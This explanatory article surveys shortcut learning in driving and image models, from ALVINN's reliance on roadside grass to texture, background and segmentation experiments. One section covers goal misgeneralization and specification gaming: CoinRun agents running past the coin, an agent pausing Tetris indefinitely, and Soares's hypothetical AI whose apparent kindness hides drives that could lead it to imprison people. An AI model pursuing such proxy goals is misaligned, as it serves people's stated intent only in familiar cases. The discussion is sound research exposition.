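# Shortcut learning in driving and vision models, and what it shows about learned concepts and values

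## What a shortcut is, and what it means to learn the wrong concept

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model scores well by relying on a feature that merely occurs alongside the right answer in its training data. The model then performs poorly on data where the two no longer occur together. Researchers have found this problem in image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and self-driving cars. It matters beyond the individual errors because a model that succeeds for the wrong reason may not have learned the category its developers meant to teach.

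An early case is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. Dean Pomerleau developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. A person drove for a few minutes while the network adjusted its connections to reproduce the driver's steering. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes a network trained this way on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It drove for about four miles. Then, at a bridge where concrete barriers replaced the grass verge, it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene.

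The network's strongest connections, which ran from the upper corners of the image, showed why. Throughout training, the upper left corner had contained only grass. The further left the van drifted, the larger the patch of grass appeared and the more the driver steered right, so the size of the patch predicted the steering. The average steering error more than doubled on test images with a guardrail where the grass had been. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau worked this out only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images.

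Pomerleau first tried adding random noise to every pixel, but this made the steering worse because it blurred the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass intact. He then recoloured or added one solid patch in three out of four presentations of the training images, usually near the upper corners, so that the edges of the picture were no longer a reliable guide. A network trained on the same drive with these alterations steered about as well past guardrails as elsewhere. It covered 21.2 miles of the same highway before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering.

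### Shortcuts and cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by how well they generalize. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have classified all of these pictures correctly: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network learned to go by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout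 but no better than chance when position no longer matched the object.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an accompanying cue no longer matches the intended category. Such a cue is called a *spurious cue* because it occurs with the right answer in the training data but does not make the answer right. A *core cue* is a feature that makes the answer right, according to the people who set the task. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters later. For ALVINN, the grass was a spurious cue, the lane markings were a core cue, and the bridge caused the shift. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) write the same idea as x = (x_c, a), where the input x consists of core features x_c and a spurious attribute a. The label y is correlated with both in training,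 but in a new environment a changes while x_c still predicts y.

A spurious cue can still be informative. Mile after mile, the patch of grass indicated where the van was on the road. It counts as spurious only because Pomerleau wanted a network that could also cross bridges. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations about it.

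The best-known forerunner of shortcut learning in models is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. Hans gave 50 right answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when he could not, and he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He was watching for a slight release of tension in the person's posture as the taps reached the right number. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from comparative psychology, which had to learn caution from such episodes. Under this rule, researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model has the ability,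 but the model may still have it.

### How a driving system learns and how researchers test it

A driving system has to perceive what is around the car, predict how other road users will move, and plan a path. Engineers can build a separate module for each job, or train one network, called an end-to-end driving model, that turns sensor input into a planned path or controls. A single network is appealing because errors do not accumulate from one stage to the next, according to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). The two designs can overlap. UniAD, an influential end-to-end model, still contains parts for tracking, mapping and forecasting, as *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes, and a learned planner uses the features they compute.

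Most such models learn at least partly by imitation learning, which means they are trained to copy the recorded actions of an expert, here a driver. ALVINN learned this way on a small scale. The recordings contain what the driver did and what the sensors registered, but not which parts of the scene made the driver act. A feature that regularly accompanies braking can therefore predict the driver's braking as well as the actual reason for it does.

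Only some tests would reveal this. An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with the recorded one. If the plan drifts half a metre to the left, the next image still shows the road from where the human driver was, so the error doesn't affect what the model sees. In a closed-loop test the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action changes what its sensors receive next. The two tests can give opposite results. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that driving models given the car's past positions as well as the current scene matched recorded driving better, but drove worse, than models given only the current scene.

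A more recent experiment shows that a planner can score well on a benchmark without seeing the current traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a planner's camera view with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same spot, which contain the road layout but not the current traffic. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that mostly scores a four-second plan made from a single moment, the planner scored 91.1 points, against 93.7 with cameras. On Bench2Drive, which runs whole routes in closed loop, it scored 34.7, against 61.0 with cameras.

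### Wrong concepts, wrong goals and wrong instructions

Whether ALVINN had the wrong concept of a road depends on what a concept is. One workable definition is that a concept is a way of sorting cases, including new ones. Two sorters share a concept if they would also agree about cases that neither has met. Agreement on the training data is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept, since many ways of sorting agree there. Geirhos and colleagues show pairs of images that people put in the same category but networks don't, and other pairs that networks group together although people see nothing in common. For example, a network may label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. They conclude that the networks do generalise, but in a direction nobody intended.

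The definition needs a qualification, because sorting is evidence about a concept only if the person or model doing it had the relevant information and enough experience to use it. A walker who mistakes a cow for a boulder in thick fog, for example, does not have an unusual concept of cows. In real failures, people often disagree about whether the person or model had that information and experience.

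*Concept misgeneralization* occurs when a model applies a category as people do in familiar cases but extends it differently to new ones. A standard example is a classifier that has seen huskies only on snow and has in effect learned to detect snow. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach.

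The usual example of the latter is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for reaching the coin on levels where it always lay at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin. The intended objective was to reach the coin, but the agents behaved as if it were to reach the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

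Counting collected coins can mislead here, because the coin often lies in the agent's way. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as one of goals only if the model could have done the intended task in the new setting. One of their examples is an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent's goal was at fault, because it followed the new partner skilfully despite repeated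 penalties.

Both of these differ from a badly specified objective. An algorithm that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing did what its score rewarded, so the fault was in the score. In CoinRun, the reward was correct because only the coin earned points, but the training levels gave the agent no way to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the term "misgeneralization" conflates two problems. He imagines an AI that tells jokes and buys flowers during training and so appears to be trying to make people happy. It might be pursuing a slightly wrong concept of happiness, one that matches ours in ordinary cases but that a powerful enough AI could satisfy by locking people in cells and dosing them with opiates. Or it might never have pursued happiness at all. Its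 kind behaviour in training might have come from a mixture of other drives, such as drives for energy or memory, that produces different behaviour when circumstances change. Soares compares the second case to primates inventing condoms. They had never been guided by a concept of genetic fitness, so they did not misapply one.

He adds that a capable AI will probably understand what people mean by happiness, but that it is hard to make the AI pursue happiness in that sense. Readers of the post disputed the division. One thought the off-centre concept was just a special case of having the wrong goal. Another classed it as misspecification, because an AI rewarded for making people happy performs well on its training objective even when it does so by unwelcome means. Another reply defended the word "misgeneralization" as the programmer's judgment, which makes no claim about what the AI thinks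 it is doing.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of trials. This was a mistake only if the trainers cared about shape rather than colour, and the agent could not have learned from its training which one they cared about.

### Three diagnoses of a failure

When a model fails on a new case, it may have the wrong category. It may instead have a sound category but poor sensing, or too little data to apply the category reliably. Or it may classify the case correctly internally and still act wrongly, because the part that chooses the action does not use the classification or overrides it. A crash or a low score alone does not show which of these happened.

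To show that a model has learned the wrong category, an experimenter has to vary the cues independently. If the core cue stays visible, only the spurious cue changes, and the model's answer changes with it, the model has learned the wrong category. Such a model should improve with examples that separate the cues, but not much with more data of the same kind. ALVINN meets this standard fairly well. The images with guardrails still contained enough information to steer by, and the retrained network used it. Pomerleau also doubted that a longer training drive would have solved the problem, because grass is a good guide over many miles of highway and bridges are rare.

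Poor sensing produces a different pattern of errors. They increase with darkness, glare or distance and don't consistently follow one accompanying cue. A better sensor reduces them, and people shown only what the sensor recorded tend to make similar mistakes. If the problem is too little data, errors should be concentrated in rare kinds of cases and decrease as ordinary examples of those kinds are added.

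The best evidence that a system recognised a category but overrode it in its decision is a record from inside the system, such as a log in which the perception software labels a pedestrian correctly and the planner keeps the car moving anyway. Outward behaviour alone is not enough to show this. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the right label from a network's internal activity, though a probe may recover information that the network never uses. Shah and colleagues suggest that if brief tuning produces the right behaviour much faster than learning from scratch would, the capability was probably there already.

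Statistics from the training data cannot be used to tell a shortcut from a true cause. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that a cue that accompanies the true cause in every recorded environment looks just like a cause. To tell them apart, someone has to change one without the other, or wait for a situation where they occur separately.

### The inference under examination

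Failures like ALVINN's can serve as premises in an argument about the values that language models acquire in training, where "values" means the standards by which a model prefers one answer or action to another. The argument has three steps:

1. Trained models rely on spurious cues.
2. Their categories therefore differ from human ones, even where the two agree on familiar cases.
3. The values that models learn will therefore differ from human values in the same way.

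Experiments that separate the cues can test step 1. Step 2 needs more evidence, because it holds for a given failure only if none of poor sensing, too little data or an overridden category explains that failure better. Step 3 moves from classifying things to choosing between actions. Soares's distinction applies here, because a language model could have a skewed concept of honesty, or an accurate one that its choices do not follow.

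## Why training can favour a spurious cue

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its average error on the training examples. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that this process does not distinguish spurious cues from core ones. Relying on any cue that predicts the labels reduces the error, as relying on the grass did for ALVINN. Sometimes the spurious cue predicts the labels better than the core cue does. Even when it doesn't, a network may favour it because of how networks learn.

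### A braking decision

Suppose a model has to decide whether to brake, and braking is right in half of the recorded moments. The core cue is a detector's report of an obstacle ahead, which agrees with the right answer 90% of the time. The spurious cue is whether the car is already slowing down. It agrees 95% of the time, because when braking was right, the recorded driver had usually already begun to brake. Mistaking such an effect of braking for its cause is called causal confusion. The two cues' errors are independent, given the right answer.

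An obstacle report is nine times as likely when braking is right (0.90) as when it is wrong (0.10), so it multiplies the odds in favour of braking by 9. A car that is already slowing multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Because the cues err independently, the two factors multiply and their logarithms add. With each cue written as +1 for "brake" and −1 for "don't brake", the result is:

log-odds of braking = ln 9 × core + ln 19 × spurious ≈ 2.20 × core + 2.94 × spurious

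The best classifier brakes whenever this sum is positive. When both cues favour braking, the odds are 171 to 1. The cues conflict in 14% of moments, and the classifier then follows the spurious cue because its weight is larger (2.94 against 2.20). The spurious cue is right in 19 out of 28 of these conflicts, or 68%. The best classifier therefore always follows the spurious cue and is exactly as accurate as that cue.

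| How often the spurious cue agrees with the right answer | Accuracy of the trained classifier | Accuracy of the core cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

This shortcut is the optimum of the training objective, so the optimiser has not failed. More data of the same kind or a larger network would only bring the model closer to it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because good performance on the training distribution conflicts with the intended behaviour. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not contain, so the ink was real evidence about the diagnosis. But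 the ink would be absent if the classifier had to help make that diagnosis.

Changing the training objective can change which policy is best. If the objective penalises a missed brake more than 19/9 (about 2.1) times as heavily as a needless one, the best policy is to brake when either cue calls for it. Scoring a model by its worst group of cases instead of its average also counts against the shortcut. When the spurious cue is wrong, the shortcut is always wrong, whereas the core cue is right 90% of the time. However, this method usually requires someone to identify the spurious cue first and label the examples by it.

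### When the core cue is fully reliable

In many perception tasks, the core cue alone determines the answer. A clear photograph of a bird shows what kind of bird it is, so the best classifier doesn't need the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that networks still rely on shortcuts in such tasks. The cause must therefore be which of the many good solutions training finds.

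One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural network training to find simple functions rather than complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs when it uses only that cue. If every positive example has a high value of the cue and every negative example a low one, the boundary needs one piece. If one class occupies a middle band and the other lies on both sides of it, the boundary needs two.

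They then proved a result for data in which a one-cut cue and a two-cut cue each predict the label perfectly and all other inputs are noise. After training, each of the k hidden units in a one-layer network has a weight of about 2/√k on the one-cut cue. Its weight on the two-cut cue has barely changed from its random starting value and is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs.

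The same team tested larger networks on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, and swapping the vehicles at random did not change their answers. Yet one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another experiment on synthetic data, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and several complex cues were right 100% of the time. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data, although the same networks reached 100% when the simple cue was missing. Unlike in the braking example, the shortcut here is worse than the complex cues even on familiar data.

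### How one cue slows the learning of another

Gradient starvation could produce this pattern. Networks usually learn to classify by minimising a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)) on each example, where the margin m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer. The example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.007 when m is 5. Once a quickly learned cue has raised the margin to 5, the example has lost almost all its influence on every weight, including the weights that would have detected the core cue.

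The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first in the training data weakens the trained network's response to the second. In symbols, dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂ is the response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its weights.

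*Gradient Starvation* trains a network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When only a curved boundary can separate them, the network uses both axes. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap that a straight line can pass through, and the network then ignores the vertical axis. It still did so with longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods. A penalty on large outputs, instead of the usual one on large weights, restored the curved boundary.

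LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result without the linear approximation. In their data, the core rule is that the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the spurious cue, matches the label in all but a small share p of examples. Both the core and spurious signals grow exponentially early in training, but the spurious one has a large head start. It then suppresses the growth of the core signal by a factor exponential in the margin. If p shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. Without the spurious cue, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the core rule.

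Puli and colleagues explain shortcuts by the tendency of training to find small weights. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input was a core cue that always matched the label, and another was a spurious cue that matched it 90% of the time but had values ten times as large. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on data where the spurious cue matched the label only 10% of the time. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient training converges towards the smallest weights that achieve a given minimum margin. This favours the spurious cue, because a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core cue. The model classified the roughly 100 training examples where the spurious cue was wrong by memorising their random noise. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*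 (2020) describes a similar effect, in which core features need larger weights to classify more examples, so a model can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious cue for most of them.

Puli and colleagues propose losses that push every example towards the same margin, and prove that in their linear task a model with equal margins uses only the core cue. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that controlling margins is not enough in general. In the wide-network approximation, the error along each pattern in the data shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and κ is an eigenvalue that is larger for patterns that many examples share. The network therefore learns a cue present in most examples sooner. Lim and colleagues show for linear networks that such a cue can also dominate the decision after training, even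 with controlled margins, if the examples within each group vary enough.

### How general the bias is

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They gave networks a core cue with 90% predictivity and a less predictive shortcut, then made the shortcut more available by increasing its amplitude. With enough amplification, the networks relied mainly on the shortcut. An image network did the same when the shortcut was the colour of a large circle and the core cue was the colour of a smaller square.

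The bias increased with depth and was nearly absent in linear models. This can be reconciled with the linear result of Puli and colleagues because the data differ. Hermann's two classes overlap, so a linear model converges on a single best solution. In Puli's data, many solutions separate the classes perfectly, so training can favour some over others.

Researchers also disagree about where simplicity bias comes from. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) attributes much of it to the network itself, before training begins. A function f with a complexity of K(f) bits has a prior probability of about 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit halves the probability. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites evidence supporting this view: gradient-free optimisers also find simple solutions, perhaps because such solutions take up far more of the space of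 possible weights. In the paper's own experiments, networks learned from a few coarse components of an image even though the many fine components predicted the label better.

Other recent work shows that the bias depends on design choices. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on findings that trace it to ReLU, a common function in neural networks that sets negative values to zero. They found ReLU close to optimal for image classification, but on several other tasks they trained replacements that favour more complex functions and perform better. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that in simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns strong patterns first, whereas an idealised version of the optimiser Muon learns all patterns at the same speed. The paper also cites a suggestion that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious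 features, so removing the bias may not remove shortcuts.

The role of randomness in training is unsettled too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while computing it from small random batches favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a model trained on batches can learn the shortcut and suppress the core signal, but their proof covers a limited training period with large batches, whose updates contain little noise. The first result concerns which features dominate in the long run, so the two need not contradict each other.

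### Underspecification and conflicting examples

In the braking example the cues sometimes disagree, so the data determine both weights. If the cues never disagreed, the data would determine only the sum of the weights. One model with weights of 5 and 0 and another with 0 and 5 would then give the same answers throughout training, but opposite answers the first time the cues disagreed.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind. They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.4 per day with a D of 5 days produces the same early growth as a β of 0.25 with a D of 20 days. But each early case infects two people in the first scenario and five in the second,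 so the epidemics later diverge. In their simulation, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The test does not identify which cues the copies used, but it shows that models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy can still differ in important ways. If a defect were part of the best solution to the training objective, all the copies should share it, so variation between them suggests another cause.

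More data of the same kind cannot resolve the choice between two cues that always agree. If a linear model starts with both weights at zero and the spurious cue is ten times as large as the core cue, every example changes the spurious weight ten times as much as the core weight. Each cue contributes its size times its weight to the output, so the spurious cue contributes a hundred times as much as the core cue, however many examples the model trains on.

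If the cues occasionally disagree, the amount of data affects which one the model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest total description of a dataset. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus N times its excess bits per example, where N is the number of examples. A complex core rule gives a shorter total than a simple shortcut when N exceeds the difference in model bits divided by the difference in excess bits per example. Suppose that a perfect core rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, it needs about 0.29 extra bits per example, so the core rule gives the shorter total after around 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is right 99.9% of the time, this takes around 88,000 examples. If the cues always agree, the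 shortcut gives the shorter total however many examples there are.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. More data did not always help. With enough examples, the networks stopped using the digit's shape and relied on the watermarks, which were complex but highly predictive. When data were scarce, simplicity bias had kept them using the shape, which was the core cue.

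Adding examples in which the cues conflict is more direct. In the braking example, the spurious cue is right in 950 of 1,000 moments. Adding 56 moments in which it is wrong would lower its accuracy to just under 90%. If the core cue remained 90% reliable, the best classifier would then follow the core cue. The few randomly placed coins in CoinRun helped in a similar way.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis indicates why exceptions help. In an idealised version of their network, the spurious cue's margin levels off at ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of exceptions. For p = 5% this is ln 19, the same weight as in the braking example. The exceptions keep the error above zero, so the core signal keeps growing, at a rate of 2p(1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/p). That rate is about 0.28 when p is 5% and 0.014 when p is 0.1%, and it approaches zero as the exceptions disappear. A small share of exceptions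 may still not be enough. In one simulation with 10% exceptions, the core signal remained weak throughout the run, and Puli's model memorised a similar share of exceptions.

### What the theory leaves open

These results predict when a shortcut reduces the training error and when a network will learn it first, but they do not show that a model using a shortcut lacks the intended concept. The braking classifier puts substantial weight on the obstacle report, yet the report changes only the model's confidence, which is 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict, and never its decision. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with many exceptions, separate groups of neurons handled the core cue and the spurious one, and the network kept both. The network in Shah and Tamuly's theorem, however, had hardly learned the complex cue. Either kind of network could give the same wrong answers,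 and experiments on real image classifiers have found core cues that networks represent but barely use.

Poor sensing might also explain the braking failure. A person who had only these two signals, and knew only their past reliability, would also follow the spurious one. If a better detector raised the core cue's reliability from 90% to 97%, its weight would rise to ln(97/3), or about 3.5, and the same training procedure would produce a model that brakes for obstacles.

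Which cue will be simpler for a large model is hard to predict. Most of the proofs concern small or idealised networks and two separable cues, whereas real tasks contain many cues that overlap and only partly predict the answer. There is some evidence that the bias towards simplicity is strong in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work that constructed noisy datasets from which Transformers failed to learn because of this bias. But Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex rules easier to learn, since the model has already learned much of the structure they require. A pretrained model may therefore easily learn a rule that is too complex for a network trained from scratch.

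## Experiments on image classifiers and street-scene perception

Photographs contain many cues, and researchers cannot tell from a high test score which ones a classifier uses. To find out, they edit the photographs to separate the cues, much as Pomerleau did when he painted over the grass in ALVINN's training images.

### How a cue-conflict test works

In a cue-conflict test, an experimenter makes two cues point to different answers and records which one the model follows. The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, where the cues usually disagree slightly about a single quantity. If one cue indicates a length of 10 cm and another 12 cm, an observer who answers 11.5 cm has given the second cue a weight of 0.75. An ideal observer gives more weight to the more reliable cue.

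*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies this method to models that take both images and text. It uses a model's errors when given only one cue to estimate how reliable that cue is for the model, and calculates the ideal weights from these estimates. Across models, the ideal weight on the image ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, but the actual weight ranged from 0.01 to 0.49. The image weight fell furthest below the ideal in the two models that were worst at reading a ruler in the image.

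A classifier gives a single label, such as "cat" or "elephant", so experimenters count how often its labels match each cue. The count means little unless the model can recognise each cue on its own. Experimenters also have to rule out the possibility that editing the images caused the errors.

### Texture against shape

The best-known test of this kind uses images in which an object's shape conflicts with its surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across an image. The networks dated from 2012 to 2015 and had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.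 They used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figure was 22.1%, and for the other three networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

The team then trained a new ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its share of shape answers was 81%. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs required little use of it. The team found further support for this in a network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet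 photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

This became the standard account of how CNNs see, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in the test:

- The "texture" images also carried colour and pieces of outline.
- The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, so it took up more of the image than the shape did.
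- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

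| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape reduced the older ResNet-50's performance far more than reducing texture did. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, came close to the human figures in every column. But the smoothing leaves some texture, and the shuffling adds artificial edges, which may resemble alterations that some of the newer models were trained on.

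Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise a more basic problem with the conflict images, many of which are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they named the shape in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about the texture. The usual score hides this because it is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues built cleaner images that isolate each cue, and on these ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. Two newer families of models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that, on the original images, generative models also lean much more towards shape than traditional CNNs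 do.

The claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture has not held up well. A narrower claim is still supported, because the older ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, while people kept 76%. Even so, calling texture a spurious cue is an overstatement. Skin texture is a property of the elephant itself, unlike the grass on a verge, which is not part of the road. Texture would also be the core cue for someone sorting materials rather than animals.

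### Objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

A background is easier to call spurious, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a commercial image tagger correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but that "cow" was missing from its top five labels for cows on a beach.

The main experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that wild animals trigger by moving past. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest had an error rate of 19% on new pictures from those locations and 41% on pictures from nine other locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, removing most of the background, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but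 the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The experiment demonstrates a distribution shift but doesn't isolate the cue responsible, because new locations also differ in lighting, camera angle and distance. The paper is nonetheless often cited as evidence that classifiers rely on backgrounds. Researchers still use the pictures to test whether models generalise across regions, as *WildIng* (2026) does.

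Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one set, the background came from a picture of the same class, and in the other, from a picture of a random class. Both sets have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on the nine classes.

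Models trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Using sixteen times as much ordinary training data raised accuracy but hardly changed the gap in accuracy between images with matching backgrounds and images with random ones. Training on images with random backgrounds nearly closed the gap but somewhat lowered accuracy on normal photographs. Both results would be expected if the models had learned a shortcut.

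Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate models were less easily misled by backgrounds, although they were also better at using them. Newer models still have this problem. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. They measured relatedness by how similarly ten trained classifiers represent the classes. All 35 models they tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairings. On some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose with the mismatch. Other measures of distance, such as one based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, produced different curves, so the steady decline depends partly on how one measures mismatch.

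### Street scenes

For driving, the relevant task is often semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, sidewalk, car and so on. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, erased one object at a time from photographs, filled the hole with plausible background, and checked whether the labels on the rest of the picture changed. They measured the change by intersection over union, which is the area where the model's region and the true region overlap, divided by the total area the two cover.

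Erasing a car noticeably changed this score for the road in 21% of images and for the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the model marked a sidewalk where there was none, even though the road was still visible except where the car had been. Clumsy editing is an unlikely explanation, because erasing most other objects had little effect on any given class.

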